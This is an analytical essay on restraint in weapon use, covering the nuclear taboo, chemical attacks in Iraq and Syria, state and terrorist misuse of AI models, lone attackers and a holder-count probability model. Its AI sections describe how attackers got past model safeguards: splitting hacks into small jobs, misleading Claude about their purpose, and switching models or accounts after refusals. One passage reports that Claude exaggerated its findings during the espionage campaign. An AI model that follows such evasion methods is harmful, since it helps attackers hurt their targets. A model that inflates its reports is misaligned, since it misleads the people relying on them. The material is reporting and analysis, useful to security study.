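One objection to the survey is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Respondents spent a few minutes on a story that gave the number of deaths on each side. A president would not know those numbers, and would have to consider advisers, allies and other nuclear powers. Tannenwald's argument is partly about how officials think, so a weak taboo among voters is compatible with a stronger one among the people who give the orders. Preble adds that Americans might be much less willing to approve a nuclear strike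 in a war their own country had started.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that voters would stop a president, but much weaker evidence against the idea that presidents stop themselves. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* describes a decade of research on public attitudes as getting bogged down in arguments about method. Better surveys would not solve the main problem, which is that very few leaders have ever seriously faced the choice.

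### Poison gas in Iraq and Syria

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, and Iraq joined it in 1931. Iraq still used gas in its war with Iran, which it had invaded in 1980. By 1983 Iran was sending large infantry attacks against Iraqi lines, and Iraq responded with mustard gas and later with nerve agents. Responsible Statecraft (2020) puts the number of Iranian victims at about 50,000. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

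Iraq had little reason to expect punishment. Iran could not retaliate with gas on a similar scale, and the Kurds could not retaliate at all. The United Nations Security Council criticised Iraq by name in 1986 but imposed no penalty, partly because several powerful governments did not want Iran to win. After Halabja, American officials suggested that Iran was also to blame.

Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in 1991 against the American-led coalition, which included three nuclear powers. It also put only conventional warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel. President Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in writing that the use of chemical weapons would bring a terrible response. The warning may not fully explain Iraq's restraint, because the ground war lasted only four days and Iraqi units had little chance to organise a gas attack. But the contrast with the 1980s, when Iraq used chemical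 weapons against Iran, is what one would expect if fear of retaliation mattered more to Saddam than the law did.

Syria's government used gas against its own people during the civil war. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government estimated 1,429 deaths, but other counts were far lower. United Nations inspectors confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets, and Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. President Obama threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile.

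The attacks continued, and from 2014 Syrian forces mostly used chlorine, which usually kills fewer people than sarin and which any country may keep for industrial use. In 2019 Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war. They attributed about 98 per cent to the government and found that roughly nine in ten came after Ghouta. Most attacks brought only condemnation. The United States did respond with force when sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and again, with Britain and France, after an attack on Douma killed dozens a year later. The Syrian government's heavy use of chlorine suggests that it had a rough idea of how many deaths would bring a missile strike, though it could hardly have known the exact number.

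These cases suggest that a state is more likely to use a weapon when retaliation is unlikely, when nobody can prove who was responsible, or when the harm stays below the level that brings war. One of these conditions can be enough, as when Iraq gassed Iranians. Almost everybody knew Iraq was doing it, but nobody was going to punish it. Cyber operations usually meet the other two conditions. Despite the damage it did, NotPetya led to sanctions and indictments but no armed response.

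The pattern does not fit the bomb perfectly, since nuclear states have chosen not to use it against several enemies that could not retaliate. These conditions make use more likely but not certain. The bomb is also unusual because no government could use it on a city without the victim noticing.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a hacking operation the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

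The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs as well as write them. They built a framework that divided each break-in into small jobs for separate copies of the model, and misled the model about the purpose of the work. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for a flaw and prepared an attack, which the person approved before it began. Afterwards Claude collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

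Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the hacking campaign. This figure makes the campaign sound more automatic than it was, because people planned it, checked the results and put a lot of effort into building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein calls building the framework the hardest part. He thought that the same campaign would have needed about ten people without the AI.

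The results needed checking because Claude often exaggerated, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded. The targets' defences may also explain it, since well-defended organisations resist most human hackers too. Anthropic has not published enough detail to separate the two causes.

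Outsiders complained that the report lacked detail. Reports of this kind usually include technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, so that other organisations can check whether they were victims too. Anthropic published none, though Klein said it had shared them privately. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but wrote that nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up.

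According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means rules that favour the companies already in the lead. Anthropic does have an interest in making its models sound powerful. But Meta was a competitor that had published the weights of many of its models, and Anthropic was also admitting that its safeguards had failed for a time against a foreign spy operation.

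The attribution to China is harder to check. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not reveal. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

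Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but they may simply have used Claude Code because it was good at the work and losing some accounts did them little harm. Chinese state bodies have since used Claude for routine paperwork, which could not have been meant as a message.

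The doubts about evidence and attribution are still reasonable, but there is now much less reason to doubt that AI could do such work, because models have since completed attacks on AISI's simulated company network from start to finish.

### What states used AI for in 2026

Anthropic had reported a case of state misuse before GTG-1002. In August 2025 it described a North Korean scheme that used Claude to get jobs fraudulently. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes many more operations, which it links to states with varying confidence. Except for one case of distillation, none of these operations involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

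The report's largest state espionage case is Russian. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. When security software detected one of their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer detected it.

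Other governments used AI against their own people. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Two units tied to Iran's security forces built tools for identifying people online, and one unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, a city's cyber police used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents, and a local state security bureau used it for briefings on dissidents abroad. Like the people of Halabja and Ghouta, these victims could not retaliate, though their governments' use of AI was far less deadly than the chemical attacks on those towns.

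States also used Claude for propaganda, but most of the influence operations that Anthropic found drew few real readers. The exceptions, including a Russian operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic, used existing state media. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* dates the first discoveries of influence operations using AI to 2024, when OpenAI found operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel.

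A few cases involved weapons. A researcher in China, whose account showed links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build planning software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Midway through, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A group in northern Yemen used Claude for guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not say whom the group worked for. It judged that a Russian team designing a swarm of attack drones were freelancers and not a state body, though they claimed to have government money.

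Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In May, it separately found a researcher outside the United States who was planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but who used older models that helped mainly with clerical tasks and data analysis. Such research can help prevent a pandemic as well as cause one, so these cases show that states are interested in AI for dangerous biology, but not that they intend to use a biological weapon.

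All these cases come from Anthropic's customers, and the company is much less likely to see a state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Mali's system already ran on a local model, so closing the consultant's account stopped him from using Claude for further work but did not switch the system off. The Chinese researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

### How soon states began

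States have been reported using AI tools soon after their release, though exact dates are rare. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than 15 months later, in February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, who had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. Claude Code appeared as a preview in February 2025, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 less than seven months later.

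Each interval is an upper limit, because it ends when a company noticed or announced the misuse rather than when the misuse began. The intervals also measure different things, since the first ends with small clerical and technical jobs and the second with a campaign of break-ins. Even so, states did not wait for a war before using AI, although they had waited for one with dynamite and the aeroplane. Intelligence services always have work to do, so they can use a tool that helps with it as soon as they have access.

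### Armed forces in the countries that build the models

The governments closest to the leading developers have also used frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that they had also used Claude during the air campaign against Iran, including to assess intelligence and identify targets. These accounts relied on unnamed sources and did not establish how much the model contributed to either operation.

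Chinese military researchers have also used an American model. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built on an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama. Meta had first released Llama at most sixteen months earlier. Its terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

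Such uses are different from AI in the weapons themselves. The Straits Times cites a November 2025 Reuters report that both Russia and Ukraine had deployed drones that use cameras and image recognition to lock on to targets. These drones rely on small, specialised programs, a different technology from frontier models, although the Russian freelancers were trying to put a small language model on board.

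An army can use a model to read intelligence reports without thinking of it as using a weapon. The decision to fire at a person or a building comes later, and the enemy will respond to the missile rather than to the software that helped choose the target. Anthropic did not object to military use in general, even in its dispute with the Department of War.

### Closer to hacking than to the bomb

On the evidence so far, states treat AI much as they treat hacking. They use it often and in secret, mostly for spying, propaganda and control of their own populations. The harm in each case has stayed far below the level that leads to war. In the best-known response to GTG-1002, a company closed some accounts, which is far milder than the response a nuclear attack would bring. A taboo like the nuclear one Tannenwald describes is also unlikely to form around these uses. Nearly every government spies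 and wants to go on spying, and no AI attack has left victims who could strengthen a campaign against such uses as the survivors of Hiroshima strengthened the campaign against the bomb.

AI may make states more willing to hack by making attacks harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now considers this unreliable, because criminals and lone activists can run similar operations. The Straits Times reports that someone used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to attack nine Mexican government agencies, compromising some 400 million records. The newspaper does not name any state or group as the culprit.

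Hosted models can make attribution easier. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. If the best open-weight models stay only months behind hosted ones, states will probably move their most sensitive work to open-weight models, and developers' threat reports will then show less of what states do.

A much more destructive attack could make states more cautious. If one state used AI to shut down another's power grid for weeks and people died, the victim would probably treat it as an act of war. Governments would then have reason to fear retaliation for similar attacks, but this would lead to nuclear-style restraint only if victims could reliably identify their attackers.

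The comparison with hacking would also fail if AI gave one state a decisive military advantage, for instance by finding an enemy's nuclear submarines or disabling its command systems. That state might then believe, as the United States could in August 1945, that no one could retaliate. Its rivals might attack before the advantage was complete. None of the cases reported in 2026 involved anything close to such an advantage, but a company found those cases among its own customers, and a government with this ability would have good reason to hide it.

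## When terrorists use a weapon within reach

In the mid-1970s Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at RAND, wrote that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Officials at the time worried that a terrorist group would soon get a nuclear weapon, but Jenkins doubted that most groups would want one. A few deaths were enough to put a cause on the evening news, while a massacre could drive away supporters, split the group and bring a much harsher response from the police. His best evidence was that terrorist groups could already have killed far more people with the explosives they had, so something other than ability was holding them back.

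Many later attacks fit this claim. The Provisional IRA often telephoned a warning before its bombs went off. About half of the roughly 200,000 attacks in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which covers 1970 onwards, killed nobody. Some of those attacks failed, so the share of attackers who meant to spare people must be smaller.

Jenkins revised the claim in a 2006 essay, writing that many terrorists now wanted both a large audience and many deaths. The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s and hundreds in the 1980s, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000.

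Bruce Hoffman, another terrorism scholar, linked the rising toll to religion. By his count, religious groups carried out a quarter of international terrorist attacks in 1995 and caused 58 per cent of the deaths. A secular group usually wants to win over some part of the public, whereas people who believe that God has ordered the killing may not care what anyone else thinks. Groups that expect the end of the world have even less reason to hold back. In 1985 the FBI raided the compound of one such American group, the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, and found cyanide. The group hoped to poison city water supplies with it but had far too little to do so.

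Religion is only a rough guide, though. The Tamil Tigers were secular but used many suicide bombers. Hezbollah is religious, but it runs hospitals and stands for parliament, so it has far more to lose than Aum Shinrikyo did after its candidates were all defeated.

The rise in deaths that worried Jenkins has not continued. No attack since 2001 has killed as many people as those of September 11, and the deadliest attacks have relied on ordinary weapons. The September 11 hijackers carried small knives, and the Hamas-led fighters who killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023 mostly used guns. Chemical, biological and radiological attacks make up well under one per cent of the Maryland database. Guns and bombs can kill a great many people, so groups bent on mass killing have had little need for more exotic weapons. Terrorists' preference for guns and bombs is therefore poor evidence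 that they want few deaths.

### Retaliation, supporters and reliability

Fear of retaliation deters terrorists less than it deters governments. A state can retaliate only against someone it can find, and a small group has no capital city to bomb. An attacker who expects to die is hard to threaten. Some groups want retaliation because it brings them recruits, and Osama bin Laden said he hoped to draw the United States into ruinous wars.

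Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in 2005 that people overstate how hard terrorists are to deter. Most members of a group do not intend to die, and its leaders, financiers and landlords have money and political aims that a government can threaten. The argument should be strongest for groups that hold territory, and the Islamic State held more than any other. But American aircraft were already bombing it when it used chlorine and mustard gas, so a threat of retaliation could do little to deter it.

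Supporters can restrain a terrorist group even when its enemies cannot. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and risk losing all three if they kill indiscriminately. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a splinter group, killed 29 people with a bomb in the Northern Irish town of Omagh. Irish nationalists were as angry as everyone else, and the group announced a ceasefire within weeks.

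Even al-Qaeda's leaders worried about losing supporters. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led the organisation's branch in Iraq, that his films of hostages being killed were repelling ordinary Muslims. Zarqawi's men went on killing civilians, and within two years many Sunni tribes had joined the Americans against them. The group's supporters could not prevent the killing, but ignoring them badly weakened the group.

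Groups also want to survive and want their weapons to work. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers released chlorine against a Sri Lankan army camp, and some of the gas blew back over their own fighters. They fought for another nineteen years but did not use chlorine regularly. They may have feared that the gas would blow back again and that using it would lose them the support of Tamils abroad.

AI affects some of these restraints more than others. Good advice from a chatbot may make an unfamiliar weapon safer for its users and more likely to work. A former commander of Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgency, told the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But a chatbot cannot make a group's supporters approve of a massacre.

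### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026, Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of how Boko Haram's two rival factions use frontier models. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and Jama'atu Ahlis Sunna Lidda'awati wal-Jihad (JAS). The Boko Haram insurgency is in its 17th year and has killed more than 35,000 people. The study's title, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, comes from the words of a former commander. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study as the first field study of AI adoption by an active terrorist organisation.

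*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria, conducted in the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

The former members say ISWAP began using AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Islamic State operatives came from abroad to teach selected commanders, and between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The operatives supplied laptops, encryption software and paid subscriptions, and kept helping after they left. JAS learned from other jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI spreads between armed groups by the same routes as knowledge of drones and tactics. She thinks other branches of the Islamic State have probably had similar training.

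Both factions set up special AI units, which had between five and 20 people according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models. They sent their questions to the unit, which entered them into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek and sent back the answers. This gave the leaders control and kept the skill from depending on any one member.

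The units asked about captured weapons that nobody knew how to use, faulty equipment, explosives, drones, supplies and security. They also asked for help planning attacks and working out afterwards what had gone wrong. One former member said ISWAP used to send 200 men on a raid and might lose 60 of them, and that AI helped it learn that 20 men were sometimes enough. When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases to stop attackers on motorcycles, the group asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches. According to The Decoder, 18 people died in the training and eight made the jump.

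The models refused some requests about weapons and attacks. Former members called these refusals manageable, because trained users got round them or tried another model or account. Most of the use Juelich describes dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since then.

### How far to trust the study

Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* criticises the 93-page study for relying on claims that nobody has independently verified. The Nigerian newspaper found no chat logs, account records or forensic evidence in it. Juelich acknowledges this. She documents former members' belief that AI made Boko Haram more effective, but says she cannot tell whether it did.

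They could be wrong about that. Some of them were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and they had probably heard a lot about AI in the meantime. A man who has left an armed group may want to seem important to a foreign researcher, or to blame a machine or foreign trainers for bombs he helped to make. The trainers who taught them to use AI came from the Islamic State's network, which had years of experience with small units and drones, so some of the improvement that former members credit to AI may have come from the trainers.

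The accounts are still hard to dismiss. Members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, and Juelich, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, interviewed each of them about twice on average. The accounts also include 18 deaths in motorcycle training, which someone trying to glorify the group's use of AI would be unlikely to invent.

The AI companies could check part of the story against their own records, although the group's accounts were outside Nigeria and may be hard to identify. The Bulgarian article *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to the study with general statements about safeguards. None of them said whether it had found and closed the accounts. Researchers could also compare the interviews with dated records of Boko Haram's attacks. If AI had the effect former members describe, ISWAP's bombs should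 have become deadlier and its raids smaller soon after the training.

Boko Haram therefore very likely used AI, but whether it needed to is much less clear. As HSToday notes, Juelich does not claim that AI enabled attacks the group could not otherwise have carried out. But the study does argue, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that several improvements together can enable complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement would. This is plausible, but the Islamic State was flying dozens of drones in a day over Iraq in 2017, years before ChatGPT.

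Some former members said the group had considered weapons meant to kill very large numbers of people, but its use of AI remained conventional. For ISWAP, this fits the theory that a group's supporters restrain it. ISWAP taxes and governs villages around Lake Chad, and it split from JAS's leader, Abubakar Shekau, in 2016 partly because he killed so many Muslim civilians. JAS has weaker ties to the population, so a lack of means may better explain its restraint.

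### The sceptics

In May 2026, two months before Juelich's study, three security scholars at Coventry University published the review of terrorists' uses of generative AI that found limited evidence of a fundamental change. They argued that people often overstate the danger. Models can speed up writing propaganda and researching targets, but terrorists could already do both, and attackers have scouted targets online for years. The scholars found little evidence for the more alarming predictions, such as that chatbots would mass-produce recruits or help invent new weapons.

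They also described practical obstacles to terrorists' use of chatbots. Models produce false information, and a company or the police may notice what a user asks. Only 13 per cent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 per cent in Mozambique are online, though both countries face serious terrorist threats. Jihadist movements care about religious authority, which a chatbot does not have.

The record of cyberterrorism is another reason for the scholars' caution. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". By 2026 nobody could confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, though attackers had killed many people with knives and vehicles since the warning. The scholars add that exaggerated fear also does harm. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading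 Iraq in 2003.

If Juelich's witnesses are right, some of this argument is out of date. The Coventry scholars called terrorists' efforts with AI small in scale and low in impact, and cited another researcher's impression that jihadists had no operational need for it. Boko Haram's leaders evidently saw a need for it. Poor internet access was not much of an obstacle, because one connected unit can answer questions for a whole faction. Neither concern about surveillance nor religious objections kept the group from using American chatbots.

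The scholars' main conclusion still holds, because Juelich found something close to a gain in efficiency without a new kind of weapon. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* and thinks it is less likely to produce new types of attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. A March 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, summarised in *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри*, concluded that it was unclear how much current models had helped people misuse explosives, but that the effect was probably limited.

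Greater efficiency alone can make a group more dangerous. A group that loses fewer men in each raid can raid more often, and a somewhat more powerful bomb kills more people even if the group could already make bombs. But the Coventry scholars warn that a tool can seem useful to terrorists when it is not. One former member told Juelich, referring to the chatbots, "We believe it knows everything." Someone who believes that is unlikely to catch wrong answers, and the novices in the biology trial with mid-2025 models often missed them too.

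### Lone attackers

A lone attacker has no organisation to preserve and may not expect to survive, so the things that restrain groups do little to restrain him. He also has no colleagues to ask for advice, so a chatbot could be more useful to him than to an experienced insurgent.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Livelsberger's long military career makes it hard to believe that he depended on ChatGPT's answers.

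In May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosions. He also had human help that a chatbot could not have given. Prosecutors charged another man with sending him a large quantity of a chemical used to make explosives.

Both men used AI, but nothing published about either case shows that he needed it. In 2011 Anders Breivik, who also worked alone but had no chatbot, built a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo, then killed 69 others in a shooting on a nearby island. One earlier case cannot prove that Bartkus would have managed without a chatbot, but it shows that a determined person could already do much worse damage with a search engine and enough time.

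In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of messages about violence, but decided at the time not to alert the police. No political motive is known, so this was not terrorism in the usual sense, and a chatbot adds very little to an attack with guns. The case matters more as a sign that a developer can notice a dangerous user months before an attack and still fail to prevent it.

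The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Plotters used the tools to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get step-by-step guidance. But the number of such plots would have risen even if the tools had been useless to them. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from about 400 million in February 2025 to about 800 million that October, according to OpenAI, and they will include some of the people who plan attacks each year. Better evidence that AI helps terrorists would be a rise in successful attacks by people without skills or accomplices since chatbots arrived.

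A chatbot might also make someone more willing to attack. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had discussed his plan with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and some of its replies encouraged him. Chail did not need AI to get the crossbow, but he might have given up the idea if he had told a person about it instead. The Coventry scholars reply that people become terrorists mainly through contact with other people and that technology is rarely the cause, which is probably true of most cases. But tests of what weapons information a model can provide would not detect this kind of harm.

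### Rocket software in Yemen

The main evidence for the failed rocket test in northern Yemen comes from Anthropic, which had records of the users' activity on its own service, so it did not have to rely on anyone's memory.

Anthropic did not name the group. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* says the details suggest the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls Sanaa and much of north-west Yemen. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) treats the link as settled. The inference is reasonable, because hardly anyone could test rockets there for long without the Houthis' permission. But it is not certain, because engineers may work in Houthi territory without taking orders from the leadership.

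The group had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, a weapon only a few major powers have. According to The National, its members used Claude Code to write the guidance software instead of hiring software engineers. They ran several copies of the model at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Claude refused many of their requests but complied with others, partly because the group hid what the software was for.

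Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to governments and other companies. By then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so it kept part of what it had gained.

This group almost certainly used AI to try to build a weapon. Whether it needed AI is less clear and depends on who the group was. The Houthis have fired guided missiles at ships and at Israel, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, since 2023, with a great deal of Iranian help, so the movement already had much of what the group was trying to build. A small team without access to Iranian engineers might have made no progress without Claude. Anthropic found no sign that the group had produced a working weapon even with Claude's help, and the hypersonic project may never have been more than an ambition.

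Juelich suggests that the Houthis, like Boko Haram's commanders, may have valued AI for its accuracy. AI could also make the Houthis more independent. Iran can limit what they do by limiting what it supplies, but a movement that needs fewer foreign engineers is harder for its sponsor to restrain.

In October 2026, missile strikes on Riyadh's airport killed 14 people and injured more than 300, according to UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles*. The missiles' range and accuracy reportedly surprised the Saudis. Nobody has established that Claude had any part in the attack, and Iranian help could explain the missiles' performance just as well.

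### Predicting the first major attack

None of these cases was a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, including Juelich, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, examines how mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

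Publishing predictions that events can contradict is good practice, and the Coventry scholars' complaint about speculative scenarios applies less to them. But the nine predictions describe how an attack would happen, so years without an attack would neither confirm nor refute them.

Much will also depend on what counts as "AI-enabled". Whoever carries out the next major attack will probably have used a chatbot for something, as hundreds of millions of people do every week. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would have to find out what the attackers asked, what they already knew and whether they had tried and failed before. The developer of a hosted model may still have the conversations. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the only record may be on that computer, which they could have destroyed.

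## How the number of holders changes the odds of use

Even if nearly everyone who could use a weapon chooses not to, somebody will probably use it once enough people can. Suppose N holders each have the same chance p of using the weapon in any one year, and no holder affects another. The chance that one holder gets through one year without using it is 1 − p. For all N holders to get through T years, that has to happen NT times, so the chance of no use is (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one use is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

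If each of nine holders, the number of nuclear states today, had a 0.1 per cent chance of use each year, the chance of at least one use in 80 years would be about 51 per cent. If each of ten thousand holders had a one-in-a-million chance each year, the chance of at least one use in ten years would be about 10 per cent. With a million holders at the same rate, it would be over 99.99 per cent.

When p is small, the chance of at least one use depends almost entirely on NpT, the expected number of uses. If NpT is well below one, halving the number of holders roughly halves the risk. If NpT is ten, halving the number of holders still leaves a 99.3 per cent chance of use.

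The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median wait is about 0.7 divided by Np. To estimate N for a future genetic technique, he counted the scientists who published on such techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000 with five or more articles. If each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median wait would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). If making the plague took a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the wait would be 251 years. Nobody has such a plague, as far as anyone knows, and Sotos accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms. Even so, the two results show that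 the wait is much longer when a weapon requires a fortune rather than a common skill.

Both assume that N stays the same. With a thousand holders and a p of one in a million, the median wait would be almost 700 years, but if the number of holders doubled every year, it would be about nine years. Publishing an AI model's weights can raise N even faster for anything the model can do by itself.

### What nuclear non-use can prove

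Nuclear states have held the bomb for a combined total of a little over 500 years since the attack on Nagasaki, and none has used one in war in that time. Medical researchers have a rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it can be applied here too. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if an event has not happened in n trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For 500 holder-years, that is 0.6 per cent a year for each state. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no use over that period would be less than one in 20.

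This limit is loose. The record is compatible with a p of 0.6 per cent, which would give today's nine nuclear states about a 42 per cent chance of at least one use in the next ten years, and also with a p of 0.01 per cent, which would give them less than a 1 per cent chance.

The count also begins just after the attacks of August 1945, the only use of nuclear weapons in war. Including them as one use in 500 holder-years gives a best estimate of 0.2 per cent and an upper limit of nearly 1 per cent. They could be left out because the United States faced no possible nuclear retaliation at the time, but that reasoning implies that p depends heavily on a holder's situation, and the formula gives every holder the same p.

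Nuclear states differ, so a low average risk of use can hide a dangerous one. North Korea has had the bomb for 20 years. If it had a 5 per cent chance of using it in each of those years, it would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of never using it. Based on its record alone, the upper limit on that annual chance is about 14 per cent.

The holders are also not independent. Two of them usually face the same crisis, and if one used the bomb, the other might well use it in return. In the extreme case, where in any given year either all holders would use it or none would, the 500 holder-years amount to only 81 separate trials, and the upper limit for each holder rises to 3.7 per cent.

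Risk also varies from year to year. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If the lower figure was right and every other year carried no risk, the average over 500 holder-years would be under 0.1 per cent. Bostrom also cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Mueller, think the danger was always very low, and the absence of nuclear war cannot settle the dispute.

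It isn't obvious who counts as a holder. The figure of 500 is a number of states, but people other than the head of government may be able to launch a state's weapons. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

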